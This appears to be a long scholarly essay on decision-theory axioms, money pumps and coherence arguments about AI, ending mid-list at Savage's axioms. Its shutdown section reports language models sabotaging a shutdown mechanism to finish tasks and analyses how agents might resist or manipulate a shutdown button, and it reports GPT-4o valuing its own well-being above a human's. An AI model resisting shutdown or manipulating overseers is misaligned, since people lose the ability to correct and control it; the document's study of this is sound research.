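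Someone with Allais's preferences can lose money. Call a draw from balls 90 to 100 that pays $5 million on ten balls and nothing on one "the gamble", and suppose that the person, like most who choose 1A, would rather have a certain million than the gamble. They hold a ticket for 2B. A dealer explains that if the ball turns out to be between 90 and 100, he will offer to swap the gamble for a certain million. The person foresees accepting, and so sees that their ticket is really worth 2A. The dealer then offers, for $100 in advance, never to propose the swap. The person prefers 2B less $100 to 2A, and pays. They could have kept 2B for nothing by refusing both offers. (If the person instead prefers the gamble to a certain million, the dealer can start them with 1A and offer the opposite swap.)

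The best-known response is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. The person decides at the start to keep 2B and sticks to that plan when the dealer offers a guaranteed million. They pay nothing and get the lottery they wanted. Gustafsson rejects this with a principle called decision-tree separability, under which only the options still open bear on whether a choice is rational. Once the ball is known to be above 89, what would have happened with the first 89 balls no longer matters. The resolute person turns down a million they would accept if they had started from that point, which Gustafsson likens to throwing good money after bad.

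Johanna Thoma makes a related objection, which Gustafsson discusses. Defenders of the pump predict the person's later choice from what they will want then, but judge the result by what they wanted at the start. Thoma argues that someone who breaks independence can't be held to both standards, since they conflict. Gustafsson replies that this conflict is what he set out to show, because someone who obeys expected utility theory never faces it. I don't think this settles the matter. His reply shows that following both standards requires independence (or something close to it), but a resolute person follows only the second and sees no reason to follow the first.

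*On Money-Pump Arguments* objects to separability by appeal to updatelessness, meaning that an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Software can be resolute in this way without willpower, because a designer who chooses a taxi's whole policy in advance can write "keep 2B" into it. But many planning methods work out the best action from the current state onward, and a taxi that replans like this will abandon the designer's plan as soon as the ball is above 89. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a result that, in tree-shaped problems, a slightly weaker version of independence guarantees a single policy that is best from every starting point. So an engineer who gives up independence altogether may also have to give up replanning.

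Fairness is a harder case for independence than Allais's. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either option. As with the traveller, we can redescribe the outcomes so that getting the treat by a fair draw differs from getting it by favour. That description also explains why she doesn't toss the coin again once it has landed. Allais's chooser could perhaps say the same about "nothing, when I could have had a certain million", but the mother seems to me to have a much better claim that the difference matters.

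### Completeness

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always ends up doing something. Thornley distinguishes two ways of preferring neither option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap, and unlike indifference, it violates completeness.

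Gustafsson's defence starts with a weaker reading of the axiom. An agent only has to be able to work out a ranking of any two options when the question comes up, just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. The designer from earlier who ranks routes only when speed, noise and price all agree doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because comparing the fast and quiet routes more carefully won't make the criteria agree.

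Let A be the fast route, B the quiet route, and A− the fast route with a one-dollar surcharge. The designer prefers A to A−, since they differ only in price, but does not rank B against either, because both versions of the fast route are quicker and cheaper but noisier. A dealer offers B in exchange for A, and the designer, having no preference against the trade, may accept. The dealer then offers A− in exchange for B, and the designer may accept again. If they accept both trades, they end up with A− instead of A, even though they knew about both trades in advance and could have refused them.

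Thornley replies that the designer did not have to make both trades. They could follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up A for B, they would refuse A−. He argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the agent gave up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

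Gustafsson agrees that the two-trade pump forces nobody to pay, and adds that it is a poor scheme for the dealer, who may end up just swapping B for A. His own argument starts from the caution such an agent ought to show. Giving up A can lead to A−, which is worse, or to B, which is no better, so a careful agent keeps A. He then builds a pump that turns this caution against the agent. Let the dealer announce four offers, each of which ends the dealing if the agent accepts:

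1. pay a dollar and keep A;
2. pay two dollars and keep A;
3. change A for B, free;
4. change A for B and pay a dollar.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A for nothing. At the fourth offer, it might keep A or pay a dollar for B, because it can't compare those two outcomes. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying a dollar for B and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to a free B, so a cautious agent accepts the third offer. Since refusing the second offer would then lead to B, the agent's choice there is between A less two dollars and B, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two dollars for A and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A less one dollar, so a cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

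An agent with Thornley's rule escapes this pump too. If it refuses to pay one dollar for A, it won't later pay two, and if it refuses a free B, it won't later pay for one. It therefore ends up with A or B and pays nothing. It can foresee this, so it has no reason to be cautious at the first offer. Gustafsson again objects that the rule violates separability, because the free B is gone by the fourth offer and regretting it is no reason to refuse a B that costs a dollar. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects instead that separability assumes that the agent ignores its own past choices.

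I think Thornley's argument is stronger, at least for machines. A program can easily remember which options it has refused, and under his conditions doing so never leaves it worse off by its own standards. But the rule can fail when those conditions don't hold. Suppose an agent trades A for B, B is then unexpectedly withdrawn, and the agent has to choose between A minus one dollar and A minus two dollars. Both are worse than the A it gave up, so the rule forbids both. Thornley says that losses from surprises like this reflect missing information and needn't count against the agent's preferences. That's fair as a point about rationality, but a designer would still need a second rule for surprises.

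van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, analyse the reasoning that infers incompleteness from the failure of a small improvement to settle a comparison. They conclude that such cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only when the underlying preferences are complete. The routes show why. If the designer had complete preferences and still preferred neither A nor A− to B, they would have to be indifferent between B and each of them while preferring A to A−, which breaks transitivity. Treating B as incomparable avoids this.

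The weakness also affects the arguments for some of the other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The pump against the professor relies only on his strict preferences, so it does not assume completeness.

### Will capable machines be coherent?

Yudkowsky uses examples like these to argue that we should expect advanced AI systems to look like maximizers of expected utility. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. No fixed value of an orange in apples fits all her trades, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3. Yudkowsky generalizes that if we can't fit consistent values to an agent's trades, the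 agent could have done better by its own standards. He extends the argument to chance, where he says an agent that avoids such waste must weigh outcomes by something that behaves like probability.

In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
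2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

Thornley argues that the first premise is false because none of the theorems that people cite for it states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to a utility function but don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems, which show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into a sure loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments link broken axioms to losses, but they rely on disputable assumptions (such as separability), and Thornley doesn't count them as theorems.

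Some defenders of the argument use "coherence theorem" for any proof that leads from sensible conditions on decisions to expected utility, and there are plenty of those. Other defenders think a theorem of the kind Thornley wants is easy to assemble. They argue that an agent with cyclic preferences loses money, and that if an agent has gaps in its preferences, a trader can push it across each gap in whichever direction completes a cycle. The only agents left have complete and transitive preferences, and the complete class theorem covers them. But the step about gaps is the two-trade pump again, and it doesn't work on an agent that won't accept anything worse than what it has refused. So even if the parties agree on what "coherence theorem" means, they still disagree about completeness.

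Another reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences don't matter because nobody can observe them. If an agent trades A for B and then refuses A−, an onlooker could say that it ranks B at least as high as A. That explains a single run of trades, but the same agent may take A− when offered a fresh choice between A− and B, with A never mentioned. No single utility function over the three options fits both patterns, since the agent won't give up B for A− after trading away A, but may choose A− over B when A was never offered. Only a function that also depended on past offers could fit both.

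I think Thornley is right about the first premise as he states it. It doesn't follow that advanced systems will have gaps, or that they will follow his rule if they do. That depends on how people train them, which none of these theorems describes.

### Continuity

People's behaviour supports continuity, which requires an agent to accept a small enough chance of disaster for a small gain. Even people who say that nothing could outweigh a risk to life will usually drive across town to save a few dollars.

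The hardest case is a designer who deliberately uses the lexicographic utilities described earlier, with safety first and punctuality second. These preferences violate continuity, but a money-pump argument against them is weak because they are complete, transitive and independent. By planning ahead, the designer can follow the best plan available, which is never worse than refusing every trade. Gustafsson himself claims to have only almost a money-pump argument for continuity.

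If safety always takes priority over punctuality, the taxi should never leave the garage, because each minute on the road carries more risk of a crash than staying parked. Punctuality hardly ever matters, because exact ties in risk are so rare. Treating risks as equal when they differ by less than one in a million would make punctuality matter more often, but it brings back the money pump. Suppose three routes have crash risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in a million and chances of lateness of 30%, 20% and 10%. The second route beats the first on punctuality, and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third on safety, because their risks differ by more than one in a million, so the preferences form a cycle.

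Shakerinava and colleagues extend lexicographic utilities to tasks that unfold over time. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, drop continuity, and add an axiom called memorylessness. Under memorylessness, putting the same event in front of two possible futures either leaves their ranking unchanged or makes all futures equally good, in which case the event ends the task. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the utility of an event e followed by a future τ has the form

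u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here u and r are lists of numbers, compared by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. Γ(e) acts as a discount factor. It is either zero, for events that end the task, or a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. The zeros above the diagonal stop lower-priority entries from affecting higher-priority ones.

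With a single kind of disaster, two numbers are enough. The first is the probability of staying safe, minus one. The second is the sum of ordinary rewards, counting only futures without a disaster. A taxi that makes a hundred punctual trips and then crashes gets the same pair, (−1, 0), as one that crashes on leaving the garage, because the preferences treat every unsafe outcome as equally bad. A designer who would rather have the hundred trips first, or who thinks some crashes are worse than others, needs a different set of preferences.

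The paper also shows that much of the usual theory still holds without continuity. If there are finitely many states and actions, and each priority discounts the future, some policy that depends only on the current state and never randomizes is optimal from every starting state. Agents that maximize one reward under a constraint on another lack this guarantee. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the two-number case of the taxi, because the first number carries forward without a discount. Discounting it would make a later crash count for less than an earlier one. The authors say that situations where objectives can't be traded off may be uncommon, and that lexicographic optimization remains difficult in practice.

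### Agents that accept shutdown

Some researchers want to build agents that break completeness or continuity on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. The paper reports two results of Thornley's that make this look hard. The first is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The second is that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference.

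Thornley proposes leaving out that preference. The agent would rank two futures only if it shuts down at the same time in both. It would prefer making ten trips before a noon shutdown to making nine, but would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, however many trips either involved. Lacking a preference doesn't by itself stop the agent from disabling the button, because it permits either choice. Thornley therefore adds that the agent should avoid any option that is worse than another for every possible shutdown time. If disabling the button uses battery power that the taxi could have used for trips, the taxi would make fewer trips whether it shut down at noon or at midnight, so it would leave the button alone.

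This assumes that tampering leaves the agent worse off at every shutdown time, and that training can instil the gaps and preserve them in unfamiliar situations. The rule that protects such agents from money pumps can also make them act as if they had a preference about when to shut down, even though they started with none. Suppose the taxi passes up a noon shutdown after ten trips, and later has to choose between a noon shutdown after nine trips and carrying on until midnight. The nine-trip shutdown is worse than the one it turned down, so under the rule it must carry on.

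Benavoli and colleagues also change the continuity axiom. They first assume that the human's preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of those about the task, so that total utility is a sum of two terms. A large enough gain on the task can then outweigh obedience, and the agent evades shutdown. They solve this by making the value of shutting down depend on what the human has said, and by giving the instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can compensate for ignoring it. They also want the agent to allow for the possibility that the human's preferences are incomplete. Someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and so look irrational to an agent that assumes every choice reveals a ranking.

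Lexical priority makes an agent obey whatever instruction it gets, but doesn't by itself stop the agent from preferring one instruction to another. If the taxi would obey either way, "shut down" and "carry on" tie on the first number, and the second is higher for "carry on" because the taxi then finishes its trips. The taxi could therefore distract the person at the button to avoid being shut down, unless the first number also penalizes interference. If it does, the taxi has the garage problem again, because it should give up any amount of useful work to make interference slightly less likely.

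Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that preferences that depend on the instruction would be hard for an agent to learn from examples of human choices. Telling a system what takes priority may not work either. They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were given several tasks and warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over what users write.

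## What the existence of a utility function does not justify

Suppose the taxi's designer satisfies all four axioms, so that the expected value of some function u represents their preferences. It doesn't follow that the taxi ought to maximize u, since the reckless designer with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 satisfies the axioms too. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that the taxi ought to serve these preferences. This premise can't be derived from the axioms, because they only constrain how preferences relate to one another.

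### Being representable as a maximizer

The representation theorem shows only that we can represent a person whose preferences obey the axioms as maximizing expected utility. A common argument for expected utility assumes that such a person actually does maximize it, and concludes that rational people do so because their preferences obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg point out this mistake in *Rejecting Representationalism*. We can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also give the example of Jones, who wants above all to drink the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits that of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, so if rationality required only that we can represent him as a maximizer, he would have done nothing irrational.

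The same preferences also fit rules other than expected utility. The designer's utilities are 0 for on time, −1 for late and −1000 for a crash. Another analyst could assign 1, 1/2 and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead, raise each number to the power of its probability, and multiply the results. If the probability of a crash is p, driving on scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᵖ and braking scores 1/2, so the threshold is again one in a thousand. The two methods rank all lotteries the same way, because the base-2 logarithm of the second score is the expected utility. But the step from late to crash is 999 times the step from on time to late on the first scale, and almost equal to it on the second. We can't tell from the designer's preferences which scale, if either, measures how bad the outcomes are. The theorem's uniqueness result doesn't settle this, because it covers only functions whose expected values represent the preferences.

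To close the gap, the argument needs the assumption that if the theorem yields a unique probability function and utility function for someone, those functions describe what the person actually believes and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this Representation Accuracy. It has little support as an empirical claim. Real people break the axioms. For example, many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have no sample of people who satisfy every axiom, so they can't study what such people believe and desire. If we instead make the assumption true by definition, everyone who satisfies the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility, and telling them to do so is empty advice.

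Meacham and Weisberg argue that saying people should act as if they maximized expected utility only repeats the assumption that their preferences should obey the axioms. They would defend expected utility the way people defend claims in ethics, by weighing its advantages and drawbacks and comparing its implications with considered judgements about cases. A taxi designer can do this by calculating, for several specific trips, how much crash risk would be worth taking under u to avoid a late arrival, and judging whether that risk is tolerable.

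### Summary or reason

On one interpretation, utility only summarizes preferences. A utility of 999 for "late" is shorthand for the designer's answer to the standard gamble, so it can't be a reason for giving that answer. It can still be useful for comparisons the designer hasn't made. In the earlier example, the designer's answer about one gamble, together with the axioms, explains why the taxi should drive slowly rather than fast.

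On the other interpretation, utility measures something that gives people reasons for their preferences, such as their well-being. A higher utility would then justify a preference. But choices alone can't show that the function derived from them measures such a thing, so that claim needs a separate argument.

In an extreme example from Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), a person's happiness can be measured, and the person always chooses the option that gives them the least of it, perhaps because they follow a bad rule of thumb. Their choices are consistent, and the negative of their happiness is a utility function that fits them. An assistant built to maximize that function would make the person as unhappy as possible.

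In a milder example, someone receives two candidates' files, with A's on top of B's, and picks A's. An observer concludes that this person prefers candidate A, but the person ignores the contents and always takes the top file. The observer mistakenly treated the options as candidates A and B, when the person was choosing between the top file and the bottom one.

The same problem affects probabilities when we derive them from choices, as Savage did. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance of ice on the road, and cares three times as much about everything that happens on ice. In the designer's choices, ice has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and no ice has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a ratio of one to three. An analyst who assumes that the stakes are the same in both conditions will conclude that the designer thinks the chance of ice is 25%. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa,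 Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) discusses a case of this kind from the economist Robert Aumann, in which a man's utilities change if his wife dies. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, but the probabilities derived from his choices don't represent his beliefs.

### Every policy maximizes something

The theorem applies to any set of outcomes, including whole histories. If nothing limits which histories an agent may care about, every policy maximizes some utility function. For any policy that picks one action after each history, we can assign 1 to every complete history in which the agent always follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees the maximum utility of 1, whatever the environment does. This construction works even for a taxi that aims at pedestrians or circles the car park until its battery is flat. It also works for the professor in the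 money pump, who can value ending up with his original contract after paying $60.

The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behaviour once we restrict the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are again on time, late and crash, and the taxi brakes when the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is 0.2, drives on when it is 0.4, and brakes again when it is 0.6. The expected utility of braking is the same in all three cases. The expected utility of driving on changes in a straight line as the probability rises, so it can't be lower than that of braking, then higher, then lower again. The only utility function consistent with these choices gives all three outcomes the same value, which makes it consistent with any behaviour.

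A taxi that brakes at an estimated probability of 0.2 and drives on at 0.4 is easier to fit, but unless the utility function assigns every outcome the same value, it must rank a crash above arriving on time. Most people would take that ranking as a sign of a fault, based on an assumption about what a taxi is for. If the outcomes also recorded the taxi's probability estimate before it acted, sensible-looking values could fit either taxi. For example, the designer could say that being late after an estimate of 0.4 is especially bad.

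Economists face the same choice about how finely to describe outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues discuss Amartya Sen's example of someone who likes large apples but doesn't want to look greedy, so they always take the second largest. Removing the largest apple changes which of the others they pick, so no ranking of apples alone fits their choices. A ranking that also includes how greedy each choice looks does fit, but it is little use to a researcher who only has records of which apples people took.

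### Shah and Grace on coherence

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses the construction to argue that even if capable machines will be coherent and maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will pursue goals, with the dangers that brings. A robot that twitches on the floor maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, but nobody would call it goal-directed. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots, which the theorems don't establish.

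One could restrict utility to states of the world at a single time, so that an agent can't value a sequence of twitches for its own sake. This is an extra assumption, and it may not exclude much. If a state includes the taxi's logs, it also includes the history recorded in them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that the question is how likely each behaviour is. She also argues that behaviour can look coherent from outside while failing the agent's own standards. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.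 But suppose the assistant only wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and has a reason to change.

Grace expects such changes to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one particular series of trades. Settling on a rate would help it waste less and get more of what it already wanted, which would make it look more goal-directed.

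These positions are compatible, since Shah's is about what coherence logically implies and Grace's is about which agents we should expect to see. But Grace's argument needs the second interpretation of utility. If preferences are only a summary of behaviour, the assistant's purchases cannot frustrate its preferences, because it has none apart from those purchases. So her argument only applies to systems with something like preferences inside them, and whether a given system has any depends on its internal workings.

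The size of the effect is also unknown. Grace notes that people still give Allais's inconsistent answers after hundreds of thousands of years of whatever pressure towards coherence there is. In her AI Impacts summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she writes that to reform itself, an agent has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. She accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. A taxi that can't edit its own objective fails the last condition, so its engineers would have to make any correction. They would correct it towards what they want, and coherence might be only a side effect.

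### What economists use axioms for

Gilboa and colleagues ask why economists who only want to predict behaviour should care about representation theorems. If 78% of the people in a survey behave as utility maximizers, then 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms, and the theory fits the data equally well in either form. Part of their answer is that axioms tie a term like "utility" to observable choices and show which part of a failed theory to replace. Their main answer is that axioms persuade people, through arguments they would accept and might use in the next debate rather than through trickery.

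Someone who finds it absurd to maximize a function when emotions are involved may readily agree that preferences should be complete and transitive. The theorem implies that they have then agreed to behave like a maximizer, and they may decide to work out their own utility function. Between 1948 and 1951, Savage similarly used von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to convince the economists Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz that expected utility should be the standard model of choice under risk. They could not wait for the evidence, because economists had yet to develop the theories that would use the model. Gilboa and colleagues think axioms can also help when every available theory is known to fail somewhere, or when important cases, such as traders under extreme stress, are hard to test.

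This partly answers the objection that "as if" conclusions only repeat their premises. People don't see everything their assumptions imply, so a restatement can lead them to accept a conclusion or to give up an assumption. For example, a designer who accepted independence in the abstract may drop it on learning that it fixes a single rate of exchange between lateness and crashes, however dangerous the trip already is.

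### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have recently begun fitting utility functions to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the answers vary, they asked most questions ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

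They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has the higher mean, the model should usually choose x, and more reliably when the gap is large compared with the noise. So the spacing of these utilities comes from how often the model picks each option, whereas in the standard gamble it comes from risks the designer would accept.

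A good fit here is informative, unlike the 1-and-0 construction, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs and the researchers tested the fitted utilities on choices they had left out of the fitting. As models became more capable, the fit improved and the utilities of lotteries moved closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

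Newer models give similar results on forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, for outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper argues that such preferences can fail to work as incentives, which it calls a gap between utility and behaviour.

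The fitted utilities are also fairly stable when only the form of the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels and added pages of unrelated software logs, and the rankings in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) contrasts this with earlier questionnaire studies, where the language of the prompt or the order of the questions changed the answers considerably. But its thesis is that the context in which people deploy a model changes the model's preferences.

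An experiment in *Utility Engineering* shows how large such a change can be. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. So a fitted utility function describes a model together with its instructions, and a single sentence of instructions can change the function greatly.

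Forced choices also make it hard to tell whether preferences are complete. When the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. In support, they show that averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, makes the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. But a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes might produce the same even split. Adding $10 to one of the outcomes, like the extra dollar with the Fabergé egg, would help to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

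The most widely applicable warning comes from the exchange rates that the researchers calculated. For each good, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units, then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. If two countries' curves have the same a, and their values of b differ by a ln 10, then ten lives in one country are worth one in the other. On GPT-4o's curves, roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

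Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Besides the models' choices, they cite the finding that a linear function of a model's internal activity can predict the fitted utilities, and does so better in larger models. This is more relevant to what a model values than choices alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information when it acts. To show that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

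Even if GPT-4o does act on these utilities, the close fit of the curves doesn't justify trading lives at those rates. The researchers call the rates morally concerning and propose replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. They used a language model to simulate an assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on its votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen. They chose an assembly because they thought it was a fair way to settle contested moral questions, but they could have used the same method to train the model on another group's votes.

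## The loss function that statistics takes as given

In the standard gamble, all the probabilities are given, but a self-driving taxi approaching a kerb has to estimate from camera data how likely a pedestrian is to step out. Whether it should brake is therefore partly a statistical question. Statistics has a detailed theory of how to use such data once someone has supplied a loss function, but it gives little help in choosing one. People's choices don't reveal the loss function either, unless something else determines the probabilities.

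### Wald's decision problem

Wald's framework has a set of states, a set of actions and a loss for each combination of the two. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats it as a game against a player called Nature, who picks the state without regard to the action. Usually the decision maker sees data before choosing an action, and the probability of each observation depends on the state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation.

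Suppose that the loss is 0 for arriving on time, 1 for arriving late and 200 for a crash. (All figures in this example are invented.) The regret is then 1 for braking needlessly and 199 for failing to brake when a pedestrian steps out. The camera system raises an alarm for 99% of pedestrians who are about to step out and for 10% of those who are not. A rule's risk in a given state is its expected loss over the camera's possible reports. The last column gives the average of the two risks, assuming that 10% of pedestrians step out.

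| Rule | Risk if pedestrian stays | Risk if pedestrian steps out | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always brake | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brake only on an alarm | 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.289 |
| Never brake | 0 | 199 | 19.9 |
| Brake only without an alarm | 0.9 | 197.01 | 20.511 |

Statisticians call a rule inadmissible if some other rule has no more risk in any state and less risk in at least one. Braking only without an alarm is inadmissible, because it has more risk in both states than braking only on an alarm. The other three rules in the table are admissible, because for any two of them, each has less risk than the other in one state.

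Choosing among admissible rules requires something more, such as a prior, which assigns each state a probability before the data arrive. A Bayes rule minimizes the average risk under a prior. With a prior of 10% for stepping out, the Bayes rule is to brake only on an alarm. The taxi can also find this rule by choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each possible observation. Braking has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of stepping out is above 0.5%. An alarm raises that probability from 10% to about 52%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.12%.

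### The complete class theorem

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that a decision maker needs only Bayes rules, in the sense that, under weak conditions, for any other rule there is a Bayes rule with no more risk in any state.

With two states, a graph shows why. Each rule is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Choosing between rules at random fills in the polygon between the points, and the admissible rules lie along its lower-left edge. Every point on that edge lies on a straight line that has the whole polygon on or above it. The slope of the line gives two nonnegative weights for which the rule at that point has the lowest weighted sum of risks. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a prior. The rule of braking only on an alarm has the lowest weighted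 sum for any prior from about one in 2,000 to about 31%.

Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if there are finitely many states and its prior gives each a positive probability. Any rule that did at least as well in every state and better in one would have a lower average risk, which contradicts the definition of a Bayes rule.

All of this takes the loss as given, and the theorem holds just as well for a wrong loss as for the right one. Suppose an engineer reverses the losses, so that the taxi loses 1 for braking when the pedestrian steps out and 1 for driving on when the pedestrian stays. Braking only without an alarm then has risks of 0.1 and 0.01 and is admissible, while braking only on an alarm has risks of 0.9 and 0.99 and is inadmissible.

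A bad loss can sometimes be noticed because it has no Bayes rule. In an example from Hult's lecture notes, someone guesses an unknown number and loses 1 if the guess is too low and nothing otherwise. Raising the guess always lowers the expected loss, so no guess is best. Anyone who ran into this would probably notice that the loss should penalize high guesses too. But most bad losses, including the reversed one for the taxi, lead to well-defined Bayes rules.

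### Regret and the worst case

The taxi's risks above use regrets. Using the losses of 0, 1 and 200 instead would raise every rule's risk by the same amount in the state where the pedestrian steps out, so the admissible rules would stay the same. As in the earlier comparison of loss and regret, the Bayes rules would also stay the same, provided that the taxi's action doesn't influence the pedestrian.

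The agreement also breaks down for a designer who has no prior and wants a minimax rule, the rule with the smallest risk in the worst state. A taxi without a camera that always brakes has a loss of 1 whatever the pedestrian does, and any chance of driving on raises its expected loss above 1 when the pedestrian steps out. Minimizing the worst expected loss therefore means always braking. Minimizing the worst expected regret means braking with probability 0.995. The expected regret is then 0.995 in both states (0.995 × 1 if the pedestrian stays, 0.005 × 199 if not), slightly below the worst regret from always braking, which is 1 and occurs when the pedestrian stays. Few designers would want a taxi to skip braking at random for this reason. Grünwald and Dawid say that minimizing the worst value of a regret-like quantity, which they call a discrepancy, is more natural in many statistical problems,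 but it doesn't seem more natural for this one.

A designer who uses the most pessimistic prior to avoid choosing one still has to settle the loss first, because that prior depends on the loss. It is the prior under which the best action's expected loss is highest. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under regularity conditions, a minimax rule is also a best response to this prior. With regrets of 1 and 199, the prior gives stepping out a probability of 0.5%. With regrets of 1.8 and 39.8, it gives about 4.3%.

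### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage tried to get the prior from preferences as well. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considered acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. Driving on is the act that gives "on time" if the pedestrian stays and "crash" if not. Savage's designer has to rank every such function, including acts that no taxi could carry out, such as one that gives "crash" if the pedestrian stays on the kerb and "on time" if the pedestrian steps out. When there are finitely many outcomes, the axioms are:

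- Order: preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
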